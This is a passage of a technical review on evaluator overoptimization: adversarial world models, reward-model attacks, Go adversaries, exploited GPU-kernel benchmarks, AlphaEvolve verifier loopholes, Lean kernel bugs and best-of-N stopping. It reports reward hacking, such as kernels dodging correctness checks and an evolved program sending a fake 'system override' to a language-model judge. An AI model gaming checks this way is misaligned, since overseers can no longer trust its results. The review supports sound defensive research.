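Later work found the training hard to keep stable. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the robot and make its disturbances too aggressive. The paper restrains the adversary with an objective based on the ratio of cost to disturbance. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), policies trained against a single adversary coped fairly well with random noise but did worse against a newly trained opponent than policies trained against a group of adversaries. Group training worked only when it updated the most damaging adversaries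 and left the rest unchanged. Updating all of them produced policies that did badly even against the most damaging adversary in the group.

### RAMBO's pessimistic world model

RAMBO makes the world model itself the adversary. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, designed it for offline reinforcement learning, where the program has only recordings. It looks for

max over policies π of min over models T in M of V(π, T)

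where V(π, T) is the value of policy π in model T. The set M contains every model whose predictions for the recorded states and actions are, on average, close to those of the best-fitting model. Elsewhere the models in M can predict anything. Under the theory's assumptions, M very probably includes the true dynamics, and then the worst value in M can't be higher than the policy's true value. MOPO's penalty offers a similar guarantee, but it needs an estimate of uncertainty and RAMBO does not.

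In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model to minimize

λ × V(π, T) − average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions

To lower the value, training makes a simulated outcome less likely if it is better than expected, and more likely if it is worse. In the earlier locked-door example, the room behind the door is worth 100 in the model, and waiting in front of the door is worth about 50. The door opening is therefore better than expected, so training makes it less likely. The likelihood term counteracts this change if the recordings show the door opening many times, but nothing counteracts it if nobody ever tried the door.

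RAMBO scored 826 across 12 datasets of simulated walking robots, where matching an expert on all of them would score about 1,200. Without the adversarial updates, it scored 694. MOReL scored 773 and MOPO 413. RAMBO's score of 826 is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried three settings for each dataset and kept the one that did best in the true environment. One of the three settings had no adversarial training, and it did best on some datasets. When the researchers chose settings using only information from offline training, RAMBO scored 785. On six datasets of an ant robot navigating mazes, RAMBO scored 67, compared with 378 for the best method without a world model.

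RAMBO's rollouts lasted only two or five steps, so some of its benefit may come from lowering inflated values at the edge of reach, a problem Sims and colleagues identified in similar methods. RAMBO also doesn't make the world model more accurate. In unfamiliar situations it replaces unknown errors with pessimistic ones, and in familiar-looking situations it changes little. If a robot arm had lifted only empty boxes, fitting the model to those recordings would preserve its wrong prediction about full ones.

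### Adversarial and online world modelling

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) wanted a world model that stays reliable while a planner optimizes against it. Their system compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, z, and the world model f predicts the next z from the current one and an action a. The planner starts with random actions, uses f to predict where they lead, and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to a goal image.

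On 50 maze tasks, the predicted distance fell as planning continued, but the real distance did not. The cross-entropy method, a sampling-based planner, reduced both distances. Boney and colleagues had seen a similar difference between the same two kinds of planner.

Agrawal and colleagues considered two explanations and designed a remedy for each. The planner might be reaching states missing from the training data, or the model's predictions might vary so erratically with small changes in the actions that the gradient led to false solutions.

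Online world modelling supplies the missing data by having the program carry out its plans in the true environment and training the world model on what happens. This is the most direct form of hardening, but it requires access to the true environment during training.

Adversarial world modelling needs only the original recordings. It trains the model's parameters θ to achieve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ_z and δ_a of ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²]

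where z′ is the recorded next state. The inner maximization looks for the small changes to the state and action, δ_z and δ_a, that cause the largest prediction error. Each number in them must stay between −ε and ε, with separate limits for states and actions. The outer minimization then trains the model to predict z′ despite those changes.

Finding the worst changes exactly would take too long, so the program approximates them with a single step. It draws a random starting change and calculates, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. It then moves each number by 1.25ε in that direction and clips the result to the limit. With ε = 0.02, for example, a number that starts at 0.01 and moves up reaches 0.035 and is clipped to 0.02. This method needs twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. Searches of two or three steps took longer and gave no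 consistent benefit.

The target z′ is the result of the original action, not the altered one. The method therefore mainly makes the predictions smoother, and doesn't teach the model what the altered action would really do. This introduces a small error, since a slightly different action has a slightly different result. Setting the limit for states too high greatly reduced the planner's success.

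The table gives success rates for the first four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, steering a ball through a maze, passing through a door in a wall and reaching with a two-jointed arm. For arranging rope and loose particles, it gives a similarity score out of 100.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, online | Gradient planner, adversarial | Cross-entropy method, original model |
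|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |
| Rope | 17.7 | not tested | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Granular | 74.1 | not tested | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the lead over the cross-entropy method is three successes on PointMaze, seven on Wall and five on Reacher. Chance could easily explain the leads on PointMaze and Reacher. The gain over the same planner with the original model is much clearer. The gradient planner was also about ten times faster, since it took 100 steps per plan while the cross-entropy method evaluated 9,000 action sequences.

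Retraining on the planner's own corrected trajectories did not improve results on PushT or Wall. It also left the gap between predicted and real distance as wide as before, and hardly changed how erratically the predictions varied with the actions. Adversarial training narrowed the gap and smoothed the predictions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not the main problem, and that more data alone will not make gradient planning work.

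The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Online retraining did raise success on PointMaze by 20 points. It also used only 500 to 6,000 corrected trajectories per task, and a larger or longer effort might do better.

### An adversary that needs restraint

Smoother predictions don't correct a world model that is plainly wrong about some situation. *PROWL*, by Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), trains an adversary to find such situations in Minecraft. The adversary plays the real game, the world model predicts the resulting video from the same actions, and the adversary earns a reward for large prediction errors. PROWL stores the worst cases and trains the world model on equal parts stored cases and human recordings. It rescores the stored cases after each update, so cases the model has since learned lose priority.

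The adversary's reward is itself a proxy, because the designers want failures that the model can learn from and a large error is only a rough sign of one. When the KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human players was weak, the adversary learned to swing the camera wildly, moving it about twice as much as the better-restrained adversaries did. The errors stayed large, but training on them displaced more useful learning. This adversary also produced none of the 27 new action combinations that the other runs discovered.

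Under stronger penalties, adversarial training improved the world model. Güzel and colleagues compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of extra training on games played by the human-like policy. On three tasks absent from the original training, such as building a waterfall, error in predicted motion fell from 28.2 to 25.6 with the ordinary extra training and to 24.6 with the adversary, so more than two-thirds of the improvement came from extra training alone. The adversary made a larger difference on the new action combinations, where motion error was 9.1% lower than in the comparison model. They ran each setting only once. The tests measured prediction error, so they don't show whether a planner would find fewer exploits in the improved model.

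### Conservative scores for new designs

Designers of proteins, materials or robot bodies often have measurements of past designs but can't test new ones during a search. They train a model to predict a design's value and search for designs with high predictions. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, harden this learned evaluator by running the search during its training. The program starts from recorded designs and changes each one over 50 steps to raise its predicted value. It then adjusts the evaluator f to minimize

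½ × average of (f(x) − y)² + α × (average f over designs found − average f over recorded designs)

where y is the measured value of a recorded design x. The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers the scores of designs that the search found and raises those of recorded designs, so that the evaluator doesn't simply mark everything down. The program then searches again, using the adjusted evaluator.

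Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough and certain assumptions about the functions' smoothness and the network's training hold, the evaluator does not, on average, overrate the designs this search finds. The final search takes 50 steps, so it stays within the region where training lowered the scores. The guarantee doesn't cover a much longer search, and a few designs could still be badly overrated. In the tests that tracked true value at each step, however, designs found with the conservative evaluator had higher and steadier true values than those found with an ordinary one.

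The method's normalized score averaged 0.985 over seven benchmark tasks. The average was 0.750 when the search used a single ordinary evaluator, 0.829 when it used the lowest score in an ensemble of them, and 0.852 when it used the ensemble's mean. Each score is the true value of the best of 128 proposed designs, so a method could score well with one good proposal and 127 bad ones. This measure is reasonable only if the designer can test all 128.

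### Attacking reward models

The same approach applies to reward models for language. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, present Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write bad answers that the target reward model likes. Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the score from another reward model. If R₁ is above the target's average for ordinary answers to the same question, the attacker receives

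R₁ − λR₂

with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. With λ = 10, an answer with R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1 earns −8, while one with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −3 earns 31. The attacker therefore learns to write answers on which the two models strongly disagree.

It found different weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack had worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they examined.

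To harden a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an attacker's answer. They then retrained the model and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In an experiment that treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth, the peak score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The procedure took 672 hours of computing on one type of chip, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

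Adv-RM finds only exploits to which R₂ gives low scores. If both reward models overrate the same bad answer, the attacker isn't rewarded for writing it and the error remains, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation with the quality of the attacker's answers (−0.70). Disagreement therefore seems better for detecting extreme exploits than for ranking ordinary answers.

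Wang and colleagues describe a related method, APO, which alternates between training the reward model and the language model without collecting new human judgements each time. They warn that two models trained this way can settle on shared shortcuts, because no outside evidence corrects them.

A reward model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this with several attacks. The first three in the table edit a bad answer until it outscores a good one, trying up to 256 versions at each of 512 steps. The last inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The hardened model had trained on four kinds of disturbance at once. The averages count a failed attack as 512 edits.

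| Attack | Success, ordinary model | Average edits | Success, hardened model | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and shuffled words | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Swaps for plausible words | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |
| Unrelated sentence | 2.33% | – | 0.03% | – |

Hardening made the first two attacks fail more often, but it mostly delayed the third, which was not among the disturbances used in training. Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller search budgets make reward models look more robust than they are. Training against word swaps also did not reliably protect against inserted text.

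The hardened models were still more useful in training. A language-model judge preferred answers from a policy trained with the hardened model in 46.3% of comparisons, preferred answers from one trained with the ordinary model in 42.6%, and rated the rest as ties. The first policy also stayed closer to the original language model.

*HARVE* (2026) hardens a reward model without retraining it. Many reward models turn an answer into a list of numbers h and calculate the score as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. *HARVE* compares good answers with matched exploits to find the directions in h associated with exploitation, then removes the part of w that points along them, so that movement in those directions no longer affects the score. Across eight reward models, the edited versions resisted exploits better than fine-tuned ones and kept their general ability. The method needs examples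 of the exploits, so it may miss new kinds that use other directions.

### Does hardening converge?

Go provides a clear test because its rules determine the winner, so an exploit cannot produce a false win. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It chooses moves by searching ahead and evaluating positions with a learned evaluator, a neural network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained solely to beat KataGo. With less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, these opponents won more than 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman, although they lost to human amateurs. The main attack gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe.

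Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the attack to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which a defender and an attacker took turns to improve. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the usual kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness.

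The first defence stopped the original attacker completely. After nine rounds, the second defence lost only a few per cent of games to any earlier attacker, as long as it did at least a little search before each move. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer. The next table shows how newly trained attackers did. Search steps measure how far the defender looks ahead, and 64 steps are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

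| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples of the attack, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
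| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences withstood a new attacker. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside. Humans found these differences trivial, but a defender that had learned to handle one variation often failed against another.

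The nine rounds did make some progress. After 500 days of computing on a single chip, the separately trained attacker won more than 60% of games when the defender used 256 search steps, but after 1,401 days it still won only 4% when the defender used 4,096. But the last attacker in the series won 42% against a defender using 65,536 steps, so deeper search was not a reliable defence either. That attacker had used about a quarter as much computation as the defender, and the separately trained attacker had used less than a twentieth.

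How much repeated repairs help depends on how many exploits each one removes beyond those the search found. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, as in the earlier pool, and the exploit comes in 1,000 equally common variations. If each repair removes only the variation that the search found, 991 remain after nine repairs, and a search of 10,000 candidates still has a 63% chance of finding one. If each repair instead removes half of the remaining variations, the chance after nine repairs is 0.2%, but a search of about five million candidates would again have a 63% chance.

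Tseng and colleagues found that training the defender against known attacks took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much. They suggest developing ways to produce varied attacks with less computation, so that a defender can train on many more, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They also consider Go an unusually easy case, since the opponent has few legal moves and the program already plays at a superhuman level. A reward model, by contrast, has to score almost any text, and no rules settle whether its score was right.

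## Repaired and exact evaluators for code and mathematics

In code and mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate directly instead of predicting how a person would rate it. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer, and a speed benchmark also times the program. A numerical verifier calculates how good a mathematical object is, such as how tightly a set of circles fits into a square. A proof checker tests whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. These evaluators usually have fewer flaws to exploit than a learned judge, but most check only part of what the designers want.

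### What a finite test suite misses

A program that gives wrong answers on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests. But if a search generates 1,000 such programs with unrelated faults, about six will pass on average, and there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will. A second set of 100 tests, hidden from the search, would reject nearly all of the programs that passed. If the designers then send those results back to the search and repeat the process, the hidden tests become part of the proxy score.

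A program can also pass known tests by storing their answers. Drawing fresh random inputs for each run prevents this. A coding agent with access to the test files might change them or look up the expected outputs, so teams run candidates in an isolated environment and compare the outputs outside it.

Like randomized simulators, random inputs cannot expose a flaw that every test shares, such as a faulty timer.

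### Sakana AI's search for faster GPU programs

Neural networks spend much of their running time in CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs). KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks in which a language model writes faster versions of operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The evaluator checks that each new version's output matches PyTorch's within a tolerance, and the proxy score is the speedup.

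In February 2025, Sakana AI reported speedups of 10 to 100 times from an evolutionary search, but outside engineers could not confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later admission that the search had found a flaw in the evaluator's memory handling, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

Sakana AI's researchers then rebuilt the benchmark. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran a new version of the search on 200 of the original tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 without the tasks with known flaws. Some programs had false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a single false speedup of 100 would raise a simple average over 200 tasks by about 0.5.

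Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford, describes the common exploits. Some programs did no work but passed because the reference program's correct answer was still in memory when the evaluator checked for a result. Others finished their work outside the timed period. Some tasks were also faulty. One type took the average of a list of numbers that always add up to 1, so a program could return the same constant for every input and be right. Random inputs do not fix such a task, so the designer has to change the task itself.

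The update enlarged many tasks that had run for only microseconds, because program startup time could hide differences in speed. It also added an option to draw inputs from several probability distributions, and a check that rejects results faster than the hardware allows. For example, an H100 chip needs at least 0.14 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices at the precision tested, so any faster result must be false. The check limits the size of a false speedup but can't catch smaller ones. If the ordinary program takes 1.4 milliseconds, the check rejects a false 50-fold speedup but not a 9-fold one.

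Lange and colleagues built robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each program with several input sizes and starting states and measures its speed in several ways. Their search still found programs up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Before the full tests, language-model judges screened the programs for three kinds of error, with accuracies of 73% to 82%. Programs the judges approved still had to pass the full tests, so a wrong approval wasted computing time but did not get the program accepted.

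More attempts led to higher measured speedups on the original KernelBench tasks, but some of that increase may have come from exploits, so later researchers had to filter the results. For a comparison on 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest program in Sakana AI's archive that had passed the tests. If a review found that the program cheated or merely called PyTorch, the researchers moved on to the next fastest.

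Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new, often harder-to-detect exploits appear after it patches the known ones. It recommends carefully inspecting any program with a high score.

### Numerical verifiers in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by having a language model rewrite computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 problems. In its main mode, each program runs its own search for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and the evaluator scores the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates, which gives the search many chances to exploit any flaw in the evaluator.

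Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, describes the resulting exploits in a blog post, *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025). In one problem, every corner of a polygon had to be equally far from four other corners. The first verifier accepted distances as equal if they matched to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, which made the differences between the distances too small for the verifier to detect.

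Georgiev and colleagues mention a similar problem that arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the verifier checks it only at certain points. Suppose a function has to stay positive between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of these points but falls to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function but could still miss one that oscillates faster.

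Exact arithmetic closes the first gap by storing numbers without rounding, so the verifier can check whether two distances are exactly equal. Interval arithmetic closes the second by calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the true value. For x between 0 and 0.1, cos(20πx) ranges from −1 to 1, so the verifier can't confirm that the function is positive and rejects it.

Interval arithmetic also rejects some valid candidates. The function 0.5 + x − x always equals 0.5, but a simple interval calculation treats the two x's as unrelated, so for x between 0 and 1 it gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. Splitting the interval into 100 pieces narrows the range to between 0.49 and 0.51, but takes 100 times as much computation. Such false rejections are much less dangerous to a search than false acceptances, because a wrongly accepted candidate may win.

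The researchers used a conservative score of this kind for the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's movement only at separate moments, so the sofa might pass through a wall between them. The score therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best possible shape, known as the Gerver sofa, and found new designs for a three-dimensional version of the problem.

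Exact calculation can't protect a part of the evaluator that depends on a language model. Readers of Tao's post pointed out that the paper ends with a logic puzzle in which the evolved program could question a cheaper language model. The program earned a perfect score by sending a message disguised as a system override that ordered the model to tell the truth.

With the tightened verifiers, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). On one test problem, running 20 searches in parallel instead of 2 beat the previous record much sooner but used more language model calls in total.

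Exact scores on the tested cases still don't prove a claim about infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction in a space with finitely many points. They scored each construction on many large prime numbers, but needed a proof to show that it worked for all the primes in question. In three dimensions, one AI system wrote a proof and another translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the translating system, so the researchers checked it by hand.

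### How a proof checker limits exploits

Any person or software may propose a proof in Lean, but the proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts every step. This kernel, unrelated to CUDA kernels, is a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. The check therefore does not depend on the reliability of the AI system that wrote the proof.

A formal proof checker leaves a search very little to exploit. A proof covers all cases, so there are no untested inputs, and the rules have no numerical tolerance. An almost valid proof gets no credit, so a search can't easily approach a flaw through partial successes. The checker's kernel is also small enough for people to review closely and for other programmers to reimplement independently, unlike a reward model, which may have billions of learned parameters.

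In terms of the earlier pool of candidates, p is tiny but not zero. If the kernel has a flaw that lets a search prove a contradiction, the search can use that contradiction to prove any statement.

Two such flaws became known in July 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. That flaw did not affect users of comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of the other flaw, which comparator did not guard against.

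Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that an independent checker called nanoda also accepted the false proof. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Lean explains that a single proof could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Requiring both checkers to accept a proof therefore has the same limit as the worst-case rule for a panel of judges. According to the developers' account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they fixed the kernel bug one hour after receiving a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July.

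In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another false proof that Lean marked as correct. This time the flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that handles text, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Trail of Bits found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. AI helped with all three discoveries, so the tools that threaten a proof checker also help its developers strengthen it.

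### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI system proved that it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once and reached the solution after 88 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens.

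No person could read everything a search of this size produces, and it could easily turn up a long argument that looks convincing but is wrong. With a proof checker, only the final formal proof has to pass, and the checker's kernel applies the same rules however many failed attempts came before it.

The case is weaker evidence about how well the kernel withstands heavy search because, as far as the published accounts show, most of the search was for a mathematical idea rather than a proof that the kernel would accept. The agents found the argument first, and another AI model then spent 17 hours turning it into a Lean proof.

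This kind of checking used to take far too long for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take 132,800 hours. An AI system took 17 hours, which Cook calls an improvement of four orders of magnitude, although this compares one person's working hours with the system's elapsed time.

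### What the proof checker does not cover

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force on the fluid but requires the force to be smooth. If the formal version had left out that requirement, the proof would have been easy. One could pick any flow that reaches infinite speed and define the force as whatever makes the fluid move that way. A search judged only by whether the checker accepts its proof would exploit such an omission.

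Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original problem. This is much less work than checking 166 pages of argument. Numerical searches need a similar human check. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

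A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, along with a proof that wrongly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

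Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work. For one estimate, the written proof needs control over four extra derivatives of a function, and the closest Lean version needs five. For another, the two versions reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the AI system keeps revising the Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the reasoning still matches the paper. They don't claim that the written proof contains a mistake.

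The kernel's verdict does not depend on how clear a proof is, so optimizing a search only for acceptance does not favor readable proofs. This matters if the designers want an explanation as well as a true theorem. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians consider the AI's written proof technically correct but very hard to learn from.

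Software proved correct can have the same kind of gaps. *who watches the watchers*, a blog post from April 2026, describes two bugs that affected a file-compression program written and verified in Lean. One was in a part of the program the proofs did not cover, and the other was in the Lean software that runs compiled programs.

### Auditing a verifier as the policy improves

Many evaluators check only one of several requirements. For example, an answer to a maths problem may need both the right number and the right format, with a separate verifier for the format. Designers who have tested such a verifier on a weak policy need to know whether it will stay reliable after the policy is trained. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a common way of measuring this reliability can give the wrong result.

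Their measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They tested a format verifier on school maths problems and a feasibility verifier on simplified engine designs, which also had to meet a second requirement to count as successes.

| | Maths, before training | Maths, after training | Engines, before training | Engines, after training |
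|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that succeed | 30% | 65% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Candidates that meet the verifier's own requirement | 42% | 98% | 26% | 87% |
| AUC of the learned verifier | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| AUC of a perfect verifier | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

As the policies improve, AUC falls even for a verifier that never makes a mistake, so the learned verifiers' apparent collapse may not mean that they are making more mistakes. Let q be the share of failed candidates that still meet the requirement the verifier checks. A perfect verifier scores these the same as successes and ranks every success above the other failures, so its AUC is (1 − q) + q/2, or 1 − q/2. On the maths problems, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 because the trained model nearly always got the format right and failed only on the number. That change alone lowers a perfect verifier's AUC from 0.92 to 0.52.

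When Cieślak and Łubiński tested the learned feasibility verifiers on their own requirements, the verifiers remained accurate, with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on designs from trained policies. But a verifier did fail in one engine search without limits on the designs, where it gave the results a predicted feasibility of 0.9999 and only 1.8% were feasible. A low AUC on overall success could come from either this kind of exploitation or the harmless change in q.

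An accurate verifier can also become much less useful for search. Before training, using the system's own scores to choose the best of 16 maths answers raised success from 30% to 73%, about three-quarters of the gain possible from perfect selection. After training, the same method raised success only from 65% to 67%, about a tenth of the possible gain. Nearly all the answers now had the right format, so checking the format barely helped to find the right number.

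Designers who misread the audit can do more damage if they respond by retraining the verifier on recent outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs that analyse heart recordings and had to stay within time and memory limits. The original verifiers for those limits had an AUC of 1.00 on programs from the untrained policies. After retraining on overall success, the AUC fell to 0.88 and 0.91 for two neural-network verifiers, and to 0.57 and 0.52 for two based on decision trees. When the retrained verifiers screened candidates in a best-of-16 search, the share of chosen programs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

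Retraining with the correct labels still did harm in one of the four settings, because too few of the recent programs broke the limits. Mixing in an equal number of older candidates, including ones that failed, kept the AUC at 1.00 in all four settings.

The remedy is to audit each verifier on failures of its own requirement and to keep those failures for later retraining. Finding new failures takes more work as the policy improves. At q = 0.96, a designer must examine about 2,500 failed maths answers to find 100 with the wrong format, compared with about 120 at q = 0.16. These experiments used small language models and verifiers, and Cieślak and Łubiński did not test the retraining effect on a verifier as large as a modern language model.

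## Remedies tested side by side as search is lengthened

The simplest way to limit overoptimization is to search less. This needs no change to the simulator or evaluator and saves computation. Knowing when to stop is hard, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true score has peaked.

### Choosing the number of candidates

In a best-of-N search, the right number of candidates depends on how the true score varies with an answer's proxy rank. Let u be the share of the language model's answers that have a lower proxy score than a given answer, and let Q(u) be the average true score of answers at that rank. The expected true score of the winner is then

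V(N) = integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

With 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of answers, so the reward model's errors there matter most.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a candidate's true quality, Q(u), is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), where u is the candidate's percentile on the evaluator's score. Quality rises up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. If the highest possible quality is 1, the candidate the evaluator scores highest has an average quality of 0.19 when there is one candidate, 0.68 with 12 or 13, 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

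Their program, HedgeTune, solves for the N at which V(N) peaks. It uses a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. The designer needs this sample only once, so the true scores can come from a judge that is too slow or expensive to use in every search.

V(N) can have more than one turning point. HedgeTune relies on it having at most one, which Khalaf and colleagues present as a theorem for any bounded true score. As an invented counterexample, suppose the bottom half of ranked answers are worth 0, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are worth 1, those from the 90th to the 99.9th are exploits worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. The selected answer is then worth, on average, 0.40 with one candidate, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.99 with 5,000. A designer who stopped at the first peak would miss a much better result. In some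 of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the true score stayed flat or fell at first and rose only at large N. In others it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to search.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker result that allows for such cases, namely that V(N) has no more turning points than Q(u). If Q has a single peak, the best rule is to stop as soon as one more candidate no longer helps. For bounded true scores with independent errors, they find, much as Kwa and colleagues did, that V(N) never falls if the errors are normal but eventually returns to the average of an unselected answer if they have heavy tails. They add that exponential tails make V(N) level off, and that even normal errors can push V(N) below that average if the worst answers have the largest errors.

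They also calculate that changing Q only for the top 1 in 10,000 answers changes V(256) by at most 2.5% of the range of true scores, so a limited test can miss such a change.

Performance rarely declined with longer search in the real data that Gui and colleagues examined. In public sets of 32 answers per question, it declined only in code generation. In another test, four reward models ranked 256 answers to each maths problem, and accuracy did not clearly decline when the models saw both question and answer. But when one of them saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 answers instead of 64, and at 256 it was 6 percentage points below the peak.

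Some stopping rules need no true scores, but they save computation rather than protect against exploits. The algorithm in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses the proxy scores so far to estimate how much better the next answers might be, and stops when the best answer is already good enough. An exploit's high proxy score would end the search sooner. InferenceTimePessimism requires choosing a penalty instead of N.

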